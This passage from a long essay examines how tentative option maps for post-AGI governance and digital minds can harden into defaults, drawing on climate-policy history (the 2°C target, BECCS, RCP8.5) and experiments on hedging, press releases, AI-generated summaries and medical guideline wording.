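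Supporters of a halt partly accept this distinction. The post on political will describes more research as the right response to truly open questions, such as digital sentience. Barnett and Scher mostly defer the question of what to do during a long moratorium. Their chapter on the national project lists working out "what is morally good for the universe", but marks this as not concrete and as a task for later.

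The basic argument for a halt is equally limited. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* sets aside objections that dismiss the danger and concentrates on those that engage with the claim that humanity may be killed or disempowered unless alignment researchers get more time. Someone can accept that claim completely and still have no view on property or voting after AGI. Short timelines aren't a reason to adopt one either, because if ten years are too few to answer a moral question, nobody can safely build a permanent institution on a guess at the answer.

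The value of the extra time is also uncertain. According to *AI pause will likely backfire*, early theoretical work on alignment, including MIRI's, did very little to show how to align powerful AI. If researchers learn mainly by studying new, more capable models, a halt would slow alignment research too. MIRI's draft would let them study existing models, but those might not have the problems that matter most.

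A halt would nevertheless shape the society that followed it. Two governments would decide, perhaps for decades, which AI research was legal and what counted as enough evidence to resume. Temporary bans can also become permanent. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* cites the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests, which became a treaty in 1963, and national bans on human cloning, which governments may never lift. A permanent halt to AI could lose far more than the nuclear test ban did, because it could rule out many medical advances and most of the futures that include digital minds.

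Those who recommend a halt could reduce this danger by also mapping the options for ending it. They could compare leaving the decision to the two founding governments, a vote of all members or a scientific panel, and compare a fixed end date with renewal every ten years. The choice could be made at the review conference that MIRI's draft already schedules every three years. The draft could also require the council to state there what evidence would lead it to end the halt, so that defenders of the halt would have to justify continuing it.

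## What climate assessment shows about maps that became targets

Unlike MIRI's researchers, who were free to recommend a halt, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, may not recommend anything. In its first two years it helped prepare a climate treaty, as Beck and Mahony (2018) recount in *The politics of anticipation*. Some people feared this would damage its scientific credibility, and developing countries, which had fewer scientists, feared losing influence. In 1990 the panel decided that its work would be "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive", and a separate committee took over the negotiations. Climate researchers have mapped options under that rule ever since, so we can now see how people have used their maps.

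### Four roles for an expert

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. describes four roles an expert can take. Suppose a legislator is considering a law on copying digital minds. A "pure scientist" publishes research on copying and leaves the legislator to find it. A "science arbiter" answers factual questions, such as how long a copy takes to make. An "issue advocate" argues for one law. An "honest broker of policy alternatives" sets out several possible laws, perhaps including one nobody had thought of, and their likely consequences.

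The roles of advocate and broker rest partly on different ideas of democracy, according to a review in American Scientist. In the view Pielke names after James Madison, experts use their knowledge to support a cause, as any interest group does, so the advocate tries to narrow the choice. In the view he names after the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, experts clarify the options so that other people can choose. *Devaluing Science* (Adler 2007), a review of the book, quotes a definition of the broker's role as "an effort to expand (or at least clarify) the scope of choice".

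In the book's last chapter, *Making sense of science in policy and politics* (2007), Pielke calls open advocacy a noble role in a democracy. He is concerned about stealth advocates, who claim to report only science while using its authority to promote a cause. MIRI's agenda is open advocacy because it names its preferred scenario at the start. In a later newsletter series of the same name, Pielke adds that a broker may be unnecessary when advocacy groups together cover all the available choices, but post-AGI governance has too few groups for that.

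Some critics doubt that anyone can be such a broker. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, an essay from the Society for Social Studies of Science, argues instead for Charles Lindblom's "thoughtful partisan". A thoughtful partisan is an analyst who admits that all analysis serves some interests and values more than others, but still tries to help people solve a shared problem. The author who mapped visions of society after AGI, and labelled a personal preference in an appendix, came close to this.

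### Researchers as mapmakers

Ottmar Edenhofer, an economist, co-chaired the IPCC's working group on reducing emissions. In *Cartography of pathways*, Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015) compare researchers to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators. They reject the usual way of keeping experts neutral, in which politicians choose the goal and experts find the best means of reaching it.

One of their reasons is that words such as "risk", "efficiency" and "development" already contain judgements about what matters. Their main reason comes from the philosopher John Dewey, who argued that people can't judge a goal properly until they know what reaching it would involve, so they have to judge goals and means together. Suppose a government wants to keep warming below 2°C as cheaply as possible. It taxes carbon and subsidises renewable energy, and farmers plant fuel crops on a huge scale. Clearing the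 land releases carbon, which undoes some of the benefit, and food prices rise. The government now has to add food security to its goals, and it may decide that 2°C was the wrong limit. An expert who took the limit as given would have had no reason to ask whether it was right.

Their procedure has roughly five steps:

1. Researchers and the people affected define the problem together. If they disagree about what it is, the assessment covers the rival definitions.
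2. They select several pathways, each combining goals with policies for reaching them, and trace the consequences, including effects on goals that nobody had listed.
3. They go back to the goals and revise them in the light of those consequences.
4. The public debates the published pathways and policymakers choose. This step is outside the assessment.
5. Researchers study what the chosen policy actually did, and the next assessment starts from the results.

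The third step makes room for objections like Wei Dai's to open global investment, which arose from the details of the design.

The second step is the weak point because nobody can map every pathway. Edenhofer and Kowarsch quote Schattschneider's warning that "definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". They would involve policymakers and other interested people in choosing the pathways, and make sure the pathways reflect politically important disagreements. This helps only those who can take part, which excludes future generations and digital minds that don't exist yet.

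### How two degrees became the limit

In the 1970s the economist William Nordhaus needed a limit on carbon dioxide to test an energy model. He suggested that warming of more than 2 or 3°C above the temperature at the time would take the climate outside its range of the past several hundred thousand years. *Three views of two degrees* (Jaeger and Jaeger, 2010) traces the 2°C limit to this suggestion. Nordhaus called his way of setting standards "deeply unsatisfactory" and was not certain that he had the direction right. In 2010 he told one of the Jaegers that he had forgotten making the suggestion. By then his own analysis of costs and benefits favoured letting warming reach about 3.5°C.

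Other historians are less sure that the target had a single source. *History of the 2°C climate target* (Randalls, 2010) traces it to rules of thumb that scientists and economists used from the 1970s. *2°C* (Cointe, Ravon and Guérin, 2011) concludes that the target has no clear origin and spread because people with different purposes kept repeating the figure.

The arguments for the 2°C limit kept changing. In 1990 an international advisory group described 2°C as a limit beyond which the risk of grave damage would rise rapidly. In 1995 a German government council took the highest average temperature of the last warm period between ice ages, 16.1°C, and allowed another 0.5°C. The resulting ceiling, 16.6°C, was 1.3°C above the temperature at the time. The world had already warmed by about 0.7°C, so the limit came to 2°C of total warming. If the council had allowed 1°C instead of 0.5°C, the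 limit would have been 2.5°C.

The European Union adopted the target of limiting global warming to 2°C in 1996. In 2005 it argued that the benefits of this limit exceeded the costs, but Jaeger and Jaeger found that the figures it quoted, taken at face value, would support a limit of 1°C or even 0.5°C. The 2°C target survived because it had become familiar, although its meaning changed. Cointe and colleagues note that people first paired it with a greenhouse gas concentration of 550 parts per million and later with 450, which is much harder to achieve.

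At the Copenhagen summit in 2009, governments recognised "the scientific view that the increase in global temperature should be below" 2°C. The IPCC had never recommended this limit. In its 2001 report it had used 550 parts per million as a benchmark, and explained that this might be because the figure came up so often in political discussion. Governments were therefore crediting scientists with a target that had come partly from politics. Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues wrote in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target*, before the 2015 Paris summit, that no scientific assessment had ever defended 2°C as safe.

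The climate case shows the first three steps of hardening. Nordhaus hedged his suggestion, advocates replaced his reasoning with firmer arguments, and the diplomats at Copenhagen presented a political choice as a scientific finding. Negotiators then used 2°C as their starting point. China proposed energy efficiency as a different kind of benchmark and got little support. Small island states thought 2°C too dangerous, but they also argued for a temperature limit, 1.5°C. The case shows the fourth step only partly. The Paris Agreement wrote the limit into a treaty, but also tightened it to "well below" 2°C and added an aim of 1.5°C, so the number was still open to change.

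Jaeger and Jaeger defend the target as what game theory calls a focal point. If a dozen strangers could each win a million dollars by meeting somewhere in Paris at noon, but couldn't talk first, many would go to the Eiffel Tower. They would go there because they expect the others to, even if another place would be better. Similarly, many European cities have a speed limit of 50 km/h, and nobody needs to prove that 50 is better than 47.

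The target's simplicity did help governments agree. Before Copenhagen they were discussing a linked package of temperature, concentrations, a year for emissions to peak, and cuts for rich and poor countries. They could agree only on the temperature, which Cointe and colleagues describe as the vaguest and least directly binding part. But unlike the strangers in Paris, who all gain by turning up, each country gains if others cut emissions and it doesn't. A focal point can give countries a common aim without giving any of them a reason to do its share. Knutti and colleagues found the target useful for anchoring discussions but ineffective at triggering the necessary cuts.

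In 2014 David Victor and Charles Kennel proposed replacing the 2°C limit with several "vital signs", such as greenhouse gas concentrations and the heat content of the oceans. The climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf replied that "their arguments don't hold water", according to The Western Producer's *Ditch UN temperature target for global warming, study says*. In *getting over the 2 degree limit on global warming* (2014), the limit's critics answered that goals should reflect what firms and governments can actually deliver. Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* (2014) already called the limit the de facto target of global climate policy.

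The debate has since moved from 2°C to 1.5°C. In 2024 the average global temperature exceeded 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels for the first time in a calendar year, and in July 2025 the International Court of Justice described 1.5°C as the parties' agreed primary temperature goal under the Paris Agreement. Whether the 2°C target did more good than harm is still disputed, but it probably helped, since the likely alternative at Copenhagen was no common goal. Calling the target a "scientific view" is harder to defend, because it let governments avoid saying whose losses they were prepared to accept, which was what the island states wanted to discuss.

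### Carbon removal inside the models

Once governments had a limit, they wanted to know whether they could still meet it. Many of the pathways that met it relied on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS). Crops or trees absorb carbon dioxide as they grow. People then burn them for energy, capture the carbon dioxide this releases, and bury it. If the process works as intended, it leaves less carbon dioxide in the air than before.

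Beck and Mahony trace how BECCS entered climate scenarios. The IPCC's older scenarios began with stories about population, trade and technology that had to be socially plausible. For the next set, the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), modellers first fixed how much extra heating greenhouse gases would cause in 2100, in watts per square metre, and then worked out how the world might reach that level. The IPCC left this work to outside modellers so that it would not be assessing its own scenarios.

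At an expert meeting in 2007, participants disagreed about whether the lowest pathway should reach 2.9 or 2.6 watts per square metre. Only one group had modelled 2.6, using a massive expansion of BECCS, and even that group doubted whether it was technically feasible. Malte Meinshausen, Bill Hare and others argued that leaving it out would be prescriptive, because nobody would then assess that future. A committee investigated, and four modelling groups reproduced the result, all with BECCS. The committee warned that their assumptions about technology and institutions would be "very challenging to achieve", but the pathway passed its tests of internal logic, technical soundness and reproducibility. The committee did not test whether farmers and voters would accept fuel crops on that scale.

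Models that minimise cost tend to select late carbon removal, partly because they discount future spending. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, removing a tonne for $200 in 60 years costs about $11 today (200 ÷ 1.05⁶⁰). A model would select the later removal over cutting a tonne now for $50, even though nobody has shown that it is possible at the required scale.

The RCP2.6 pathway made 2°C still look achievable, which Beck and Mahony argue helped governments adopt the Paris goals. Almost every trajectory to 2 or 1.5°C now assumed an "overshoot", in which the world emits too much and removes the excess later. Scenarios with little or no removal existed but cost substantially more. Beck and Mahony credit such pathways with a "world-making" power. A pathway makes some futures look achievable and leaves others out, which changes what people try to do and helps produce the world it describes.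 In this case, the two argue, it moved BECCS ahead of more radical emissions cuts, and the focus on carbon prices pushed aside changes in behaviour and society.

The history supports part of this argument. The European Union had adopted 2°C eleven years before the 2007 meeting, and its interest influenced the decision to include the low pathway. The target created demand for the pathway, and that effect was at least as strong as the pathway's role in making the target possible. Governments were also slow to cut emissions long before they heard of BECCS, so it is hard to tell how much of the later delay BECCS caused, though it did give them a respectable account of how they could delay and still meet the target.

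The modellers qualified their results, but Beck and Mahony think those qualifications were lost as the results passed to the people who used them. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, who co-chaired another IPCC working group, acknowledged that the panel's 2014 report had included negative emissions "not in a fully transparent way". The second step of hardening therefore happened partly inside the assessment. The third followed when researchers and negotiators later took large-scale removal for granted.

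Delay led to the fourth step. Suppose the world can emit another 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and emits 40 billion a year. If emissions start falling now in a straight line, they must reach zero in 50 years. If they stay at the current rate for ten years first, 600 billion tonnes remain, and emissions must then fall to zero in 30 years. Each year of delay makes the cuts needed without carbon removal steeper, until an option that was once exploratory looks unavoidable. The IPCC came to say that removal "could become necessary" for low concentrations.

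Defenders can fairly reply that hiding BECCS would have been worse, because it might work, at least on a modest scale, and policymakers should know which goals depend on it. The climate researchers Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters accepted that carbon removal deserved research but argued in 2016 that governments should plan as if it would not work at scale. The European Academies' Science Advisory Council likewise advised against basing the EU's long-term scenarios on it. If removal fails, people who had no say in the decision to rely on it will live with the extra warming.

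The IPCC responded to the criticism in its 2018 report on 1.5°C by examining how feasible the models' favoured technologies were and what they would require of governments and investors. Construction has been much slower than the pathways assumed. In March 2025 the energy company Stockholm Exergi decided to build one of the largest BECCS plants so far, which should capture 800,000 tonnes of CO2 a year. Removing 4 billion tonnes a year, which is well within the range of the low-warming pathways, would take 5,000 plants of that size. Although BECCS barely exists as an industry, the IPCC is preparing guidance, due in 2027, on how countries should count removals in their national emissions figures.

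Leaving the treatment of digital minds to a later superintelligence is a similar bet, and a map that includes this option should show what happens if the superintelligence never helps.

### A high-end case called "business as usual"

RCP8.5 was at the other end of the same set, with 8.5 watts of extra heating in 2100. It assumed that coal use would grow roughly fivefold by the end of the century. It was developed as a high-emissions scenario, but scientific and popular writers widely described it as business as usual, as the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) explained in a briefing. That label suggests the scenario will probably happen if nobody makes a special effort.

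The makeup of the set encouraged people to mistake RCP8.5 for a forecast. The modellers had attached no probabilities to the four pathways, although the IPCC uses calibrated words such as "likely" for many of its findings. RCP8.5 was also the only pathway without a climate policy or a target for stabilising greenhouse gases, so people used it to represent a world without climate policy, even though such a world could have had much lower emissions. Climate scientists also had a good reason to use it as a test case, because strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation in a model.

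*The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario* (Hausfather, 2019) reports that by 2019 a sizeable share of recent studies of future climate impacts concentrated on RCP8.5. This third step of hardening was not only the result of journalists misreading careful work, because researchers had dropped the caveat themselves.

*Emissions* (Hausfather and Peters, 2020), a comment in *Nature*, urged climate researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. Peters had also criticised the reliance on carbon removal, so he had objected to assumptions at both ends of the range of scenarios. A baseline that is too high can distort decisions by exaggerating a policy's benefit. A policy that would hold warming to 2.5°C seems to prevent 2.5°C of warming against a baseline of 5°C, but only 0.5°C against a baseline of 3°C. Scientific American reported that Hausfather and Peters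 also worried that extreme scenarios could make the Paris goals seem less achievable than they are.

Other climate scientists disagreed about how much this mattered. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, objected to the suggestion that continuing to burn fossil fuels as usual would probably lead to only about 3°C of warming, when the range typically cited was 3 to 5°C. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the label but thought that doing so was "not very substantive". Both replies have some merit, since emissions are only one source of uncertainty. The climate could prove more sensitive than expected, or thawing permafrost could release more carbon. High-end cases are also useful to anyone designing a dam that must not fail. These are reasons to study RCP8.5 as a serious risk, but not to call it the normal course of events.

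The IPCC's 2021 report judged the likelihood of such high emissions to be low. But in May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on scientific standards that cited federal agencies' reliance on RCP8.5 as an example of misleading science. The mislabelling was a real error that an administration opposed to most climate policy could point to, even though climate researchers had already criticised it.

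The newest scenarios have largely corrected it. In the set for CMIP7, the next international round of climate model comparisons, the high case has lower emissions than RCP8.5, and the designers consider the old high levels implausible. One of the low pathways overshoots and then relies on large-scale carbon removal, so the set still includes the idea behind BECCS. A separate proposal for "framing pathways" takes into account that the choice of pathways affects how people see climate futures and which policies they adopt, according to One Earth's *New paper proposes next generation Earth system modeling frameworks*.

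RCP8.5 never fully reached the fourth step. Thousands of studies and some planning guidelines used it, which made it hard to replace, but researchers could rerun their models with a different scenario. The label did more harm than good, though how much harm is disputed.

### How far the comparison goes

Readers can therefore treat an option map as more than a set of options, even if it recommends nothing. The researchers who developed the set of scenarios that included RCP2.6 and RCP8.5 did not judge which future was desirable. Yet people came to treat RCP2.6 as evidence that governments could meet their target, and RCP8.5 as the expected result of doing nothing. A map of post-AGI futures could be misread in the same two ways. Readers could treat a possible future as feasible because someone had described a route to it, or mistake the only option without new laws for a prediction.

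These cases are well known because people argued about them, so they are not a fair sample of what happens to scenarios. The IPCC's 2022 report on reducing emissions drew on more than a thousand scenarios, and hardly any became a default. The ones that did had official backing and a short name, and belonged to a very small set. A blog post about the future of digital minds has none of those advantages, but in a field with few authors it could still become the standard map because it has no rival.

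Climate researchers could also use measurements to correct some of their mistakes. Coal use, emissions and temperatures are measured every year, and by 2020 it was clear that coal use was not following the path in RCP8.5. Even so, researchers took nearly fifteen years after the scenario was published to design a set of scenarios without it. Researchers mapping post-AGI governance have no such measurements to correct their maps.

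The last step Edenhofer and Kowarsch describe is to study what a policy did and start again. This requires both results to study and somebody responsible for the next edition. Governments created the IPCC, approve its summaries line by line and expect a new assessment every several years, so critics of BECCS knew which organisation to address and when it would next report. Post-AGI governance has no comparable body, and whoever writes an option map has no duty to update it.

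## How to present tentative conclusions

The climate modellers' caveats disappeared as other people used their results. Researchers who study risk, medicine and journalism have tested how readers handle such caveats, sometimes using the IPCC's own sentences. The participants read about sea levels, unemployment or drug treatments, not proposals for governing digital minds, so the results apply to such proposals only by analogy.

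### Where the hedge goes

The IPCC assigns numerical meanings to words such as "likely" (above 66 per cent) and "very unlikely" (below 10 per cent). According to Verma, Howgego and Padma, these definitions typically appear in a separate appendix. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the words as the IPCC intends. They asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and estimate the probability the report's authors had in mind. One group saw only the sentences. A second could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. Two more groups saw the sentences with a range of numbers beside each term.

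The table helped only a little. It raised the share of readers' plausible probability ranges that matched the IPCC's definition from 6 per cent to 13.5 per cent, excluding the term "more likely than not". Putting numbers in the sentence helped more, reducing the share of readers' best estimates that fell outside the IPCC's range from 53 per cent to 41 per cent. Even then, the median estimate for "very unlikely" was 17 per cent, although the sentence put the figure below 10 per cent.

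A later survey of more than 10,000 people in 24 countries had a similar result. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27 per cent of respondents read the terms as the IPCC meant them. The share rose to 40 per cent when respondents also saw the numbers.

Conscientious readers can find a hedge in a preface, just as they can find the table, but most people will read a claim without seeing either. The disclaimer in Bostrom and Shulman's *Propositions* and the preamble to open global investment were both such hedges, and they were often harder to reach than a table one click away.

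### Words, numbers and trust

Many experts fear that the public will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw a figure alone, some saw it with a range, and others saw it with a sentence explaining that it could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, trust in the figure averaged 4.5 when it appeared alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the sentence. Trust in the report's writers was almost the same with the range as with the figure alone, and slightly lower with the sentence.

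Van der Bles and colleagues then ran an experiment on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about a live article on unemployment. Readers who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure was a little less certain than readers who saw only "3.9%" did, but they trusted it and the statisticians just as much. The research group AI Impacts has summarised the paper as evidence that stating uncertainty in numbers is fine.

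The researchers wanted to know whether officials can disclose uncertainty in statistics without losing public trust. The aim is different for a tentative design, because readers *should* trust it less once they know how unsure its author is. By that standard, the explicit sentence worked better than the range, though it slightly hurt the author's reputation. Adding just "estimated" or "around" to a figure did not change how certain people thought it was. An author who writes "one possible cap" or "we tentatively propose" may therefore be relying on words that most readers ignore.

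Surprisingly, halving or doubling the range around the unemployment figure did not change how uncertain people thought it was, perhaps because they did not know what a normal range would be. Budescu and colleagues, by contrast, had found that narrower ranges in the sentence led readers to narrower interpretations. Budescu (2016) later recommended that IPCC authors be free to write, for example, "Likely (65%–75%)" where the evidence allows.

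A numerical probability also needs a clear meaning. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, argues that the panel's likelihoods fit neither of the standard interpretations of probability, because the panel calculates them using statistical methods from both. "We are 60 per cent confident in this constitution for digital minds" is far vaguer, because it doesn't specify an event that could happen or not. A better version would give the chance that, for example, courts could enforce the constitution's rules on copying five years after adoption.

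### Caveats in the news

Most people who hear of a research result never open the paper. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the original papers and with 668 news stories. Forty per cent of the releases gave more direct advice than the paper had. When a release exaggerated its advice, 58 per cent of the news stories did too, compared with 17 per cent when it did not. For exaggerated claims about cause and effect, the figures were 81 and 18 per cent. Much of the exaggeration that people blame on journalists therefore began in the universities' press releases.

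Caveats also tend to carry over from press releases to the news. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) examined 996 releases and found that the odds of a caveat appearing in the news were nearly ten times higher if the release had included one. The evidence is correlational, and cautious press officers might simply attract cautious journalists.

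Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) later tested the link directly in a trial, reported in *Claims of causality in health news*. They took 312 press releases from nine press offices just before publication and randomly chose which ones to suggest changes to. One change matched the strength of the main claim to the evidence, using "may" or "is linked to" for correlations. The other added a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. Press officers could refuse either change.

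The randomised effects were small. Headlines matched the evidence in 56 per cent of stories where the team had tried to adjust the claims, against 52 per cent otherwise. The added sentence, or something like it, appeared in 15 per cent of stories against 10 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Many releases in the comparison group were already cautious, which would hide some of the effect. The gaps were much wider when Adams and colleagues sorted the releases by their final content, but this comparison loses the benefit of randomisation. Even then, only about 20 per cent of the stories based on releases with the added sentence included such a statement.

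It helps if authors state the caveats themselves. In an experiment by Ratcliff and Wicke, described in SciCommBites' *Hitting the brakes on the hype train*, stating a study's limits made the news more credible only if the study's own scientists did so. The type of outlet also matters. Fiscutean and Rosu found that both general and science-focused media used more language of uncertainty early in the COVID-19 pandemic, but that general media had returned to their old level by the pandemic's declared end. Journalists may also replace exact figures with words such as "roughly", according to Poynter.

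### Caveats in AI summaries

People increasingly ask AI systems what a paper found. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the original 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They checked whether the summaries broadened claims in three ways: applying a result from particular patients to a whole category, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into advice.

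In one example, a trial found that weekly doses of dulaglutide improved blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, most of them on other treatment. A LLaMA model shortened this to a claim that the drug was an effective and safe treatment option, omitting the dose, the period and the comparison with a placebo.

For the full articles, summaries by models from OpenAI and DeepSeek had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad claim of this sort compared with summaries by medical experts. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles. For the abstracts, telling a model not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad claim compared with a plain request. Anthropic's Claude models, which the researchers tested only on abstracts, stayed close to the originals, and the one that received the accuracy prompt did no worse with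 it. Peters and Chin-Yee also found that the odds were 76 per cent lower at the setting that makes a model's wording least random, but most chatbot users cannot change that setting.

All ten models date from March 2025 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently.

The greatest danger for an option map is that a summary will turn a description into a recommendation. With a plain prompt, the four older models in the study did this in only 1.5 to 3 per cent of cases, and turned advice into a description slightly more often. Far more often, they dropped the limits on who or what a finding applied to. A summary of a map might therefore still present property rights as an option, but leave out that the author meant it only for minds that cannot copy themselves.

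### Strong and conditional advice

Many medical guideline panels use a system called GRADE to show how tentative their advice is. It rates both the evidence and the strength of each recommendation. A "strong" recommendation means nearly everyone in the situation should get the treatment. A "conditional" one, which some panels call "weak", means many people could reasonably refuse it. The allergy guideline *World Allergy Organization-McMaster University Guidelines for Allergic Disease Prevention (GLAD-P)* says that governments can adopt a strong recommendation as policy in most situations, but that a conditional one requires "substantial debate" first.

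Griebenow, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence-informed language*, asked 1,081 doctors and 539 medical students in German-speaking countries how they would act on strong and weak recommendations for a treatment. Given a strong recommendation, 87 per cent would treat every eligible patient. Given a weak one, 9 per cent would treat everyone, 47 per cent would treat selected patients and 44 per cent would only consider treatment. On average, they would treat 46 patients in 100 after a weak recommendation, but individual answers varied widely. Some variation is expected, because a weak recommendation leaves room for judgement. But the respondents were all considering the same unspecified patients, so they also seem to have disagreed about what a weak recommendation meant.

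A weak recommendation *against* a treatment had a stronger effect. Forty per cent of respondents would then treat nobody, while only 9 per cent would treat everybody after a weak recommendation in favour. The answer options differed slightly, so the comparison is rough. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a tentative "do not send probes to other stars yet" could become a ban more readily than a tentative "send them" would become a programme.

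In the same survey, 87 per cent of participants recognised that saying a treatment "could" improve life expectancy is a weaker claim than saying it "causes" the improvement. Only 49 per cent recognised this for "is associated with", a phrase researchers use to signal weaker evidence. Participants saw the sentences side by side, which makes a difference easier to notice. The result suggests that readers may miss an author's doubts if the only sign of them is a specialist term such as "developed option".

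Other wordings have not solved the problem. *“Might” or “suggest”?* randomly assigned 341 medical residents among three pairs of phrases, such as "we recommend" and "we suggest", and found no pair clearly better. In *Clinical practice guideline recommendation summaries for pediatric oncology health care professionals*, some interviewees took "weak" to mean "a failure" or less important. The researchers added a note that a weak recommendation suits most patients but may depend on circumstances or values, but it made no difference. In *What do patients and the public know about clinical practice guidelines*, members of the public also reacted badly to "weak".

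*Do clinicians want recommendations?* (Neumann, 2018) reports the closest experiment to a choice between an option map and a recommendation. Clinicians in ten countries received either a summary of the evidence or the same summary with a recommendation. More than 80 per cent preferred to have the recommendation, and fewer than half interpreted the evidence correctly. In two cases with a strong recommendation, including it led to more appropriate choices. This is evidence against giving busy readers an option map without a recommendation. But the researchers could use the standards of GRADE to judge which choices were appropriate, and nobody has a comparable standard for choosing who should own the earnings of a digital mind.

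### Seven devices

These studies provide direct evidence for some methods of keeping a conclusion tentative and little or none for others. In the table, "tested" means tested on statements of fact, and "untested" means only that none of these experiments covers that method.

| Device | Status | Reason to use it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the hedge inside the claim | Tested | Readers understood probability words better with numbers in the sentence | One small word may go unnoticed |
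| State confidence as a number | Tested | Ranges hardly affected trust in the source | The number may refer to no definite event |
| Develop at least two rivals to equal depth | Untested | Readers can compare like with like | The author picks a feeble rival |
| State the conditions under which the advice holds | Supported by analogy | Conditional advice in medicine leads to more varied choices | "Depending on circumstances" is too vague to use |
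| Say what would change the author's mind | Untested | Critics know what evidence to look for | The evidence could never arrive |
| Add a version number and review date | Supported by analogy | Regular climate assessments let critics press for corrections | Nobody carries out the review |
| Name the unanswered questions | Untested | Others can see where the work is incomplete | Summaries drop the list |

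The conditions need to be specific, and it helps to estimate how likely they are to all hold. Suppose a scheme depends on three independent conditions, and its author is 80 per cent sure of each. The chance that all three hold is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. Someone who reads "fairly confident" three times would probably not guess that the combined chance is that low.

Equal depth takes the most work of the seven, since a second design can take as long to develop as the first. It would have made Bostrom's comparison of AGI Corp with its rivals fairer. It also gives readers more to read, and Neumann found that even a short evidence summary was too much for most clinicians. Putting a one-page comparison before two long designs might be a reasonable compromise.

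Bostrom was honest in saying that he could easily imagine favouring other approaches, but he did not say what might persuade him. Critics would have had something to look for if he had written, for example, "I would drop this scheme if two large investors lost their shares despite a court ruling."

A version number works best in the title, where most copies will keep it. But titles can change too. In one copy of the post on political will, the title lost the word "current", which turned a remark about one moment into a general claim.

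### One claim written five ways

Take the claim that digital minds should own the money they earn. An author could publish it in any of the following forms:

- As a question: "Should a digital mind own the money it earns? It is unclear whether its copies would count as one owner or many, or whether a mind whose wishes its maker chose could spend money for its own good."
- As a criterion: "If a digital mind can be harmed, any rule about its earnings should leave it enough to pay for its own storage, beyond its operator's reach. Ownership would achieve this, and so might a public fund."
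- As a map entry: "The mind, a human trustee or the operator could hold the earnings. Ownership gives the mind something to lose by breaking the law, but lets minds with many copies build up great wealth. A trustee could prevent that but might steal. Leaving the money with the operator is simple and gives the mind nothing."
- As a conditional recommendation: "Governments should let digital minds own their earnings. This holds only if courts can tell which copy signed a contract. We are about 60 per cent confident that a five-year trial would then show less fraud than with trustees, and would change our minds if operators could still empty the accounts."
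- As a blueprint: "Every registered digital mind should have a bank account with a limit of $1 million, which it shares with all its copies. The limit is provisional, and the legislature should review it after five years."

Now suppose a hurried editor cuts each one to a single sentence.

| Form | What remains | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Should digital minds own the money they earn? | The problems of copies and of chosen wishes |
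| Criterion | Digital minds should have money their operators cannot take. | The "if", and the public fund |
| Map entry | The mind, a trustee or the operator could hold the earnings. | Every benefit and cost |
| Conditional recommendation | Governments should let digital minds own their earnings. | The condition, the confidence and the reason to change course |
| Blueprint | Every registered digital mind should have an account with a $1 million limit. | The sharing between copies, and the review |

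After the editor's cuts, the question remains open, although it still assumes that a digital mind is a separate owner with an income. The map entry keeps its three options because they were all in one sentence. Had they been in separate paragraphs, the editor might have kept only the first. The criterion now reads like a demand for property rights, which its author had carefully avoided making.

Shortening the conditional recommendation turns it into a blueprint because its hedges were all in later sentences, even though the full version uses more of the seven devices than any of the others. The shortened version omits the clause that made the recommendation safe, which was that a mind's copies share one account. A mind with 1,000 copies can hold $1 million in a shared account, but the copies can hold $1 billion between them if each has its own. The shortened version keeps the $1 million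 figure, although that was the part with the least argument behind it.

An author can reduce what gets lost in a summary by writing the short version first. It might read, "If courts can tell copies apart, letting digital minds own their earnings is probably (about 60 per cent) safer than appointing trustees." This keeps the condition, the confidence and the alternative, but omits the trial and the reason to change course. An editor could remove the condition only by rewriting the author's sentence. The blueprint could begin, "A digital mind and all its copies should share one account."

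A different editor would have made different cuts, so before publishing, an author could ask a few colleagues and several AI systems to summarize the draft in one sentence, and rewrite any sentence whose condition they repeatedly leave out.

### What hedging costs

Officials adopt tentative advice less often than firm advice. Nasser, Cooke and colleagues (2014), in *Strength of recommendations in WHO guidelines using GRADE was associated with uptake*, checked whether the guidelines of 20 countries included 158 World Health Organization (WHO) recommendations on HIV and tuberculosis. The countries adopted 82 per cent of the strong recommendations and 61 per cent of the conditional ones, and the gap remained after the team allowed for the quality of the evidence. But 61 per cent is a high rate for advice that is supposed to need substantial debate before adoption. The figures don't show whether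 the countries held that debate or copied the text without it, and copying without debate would be hardening.

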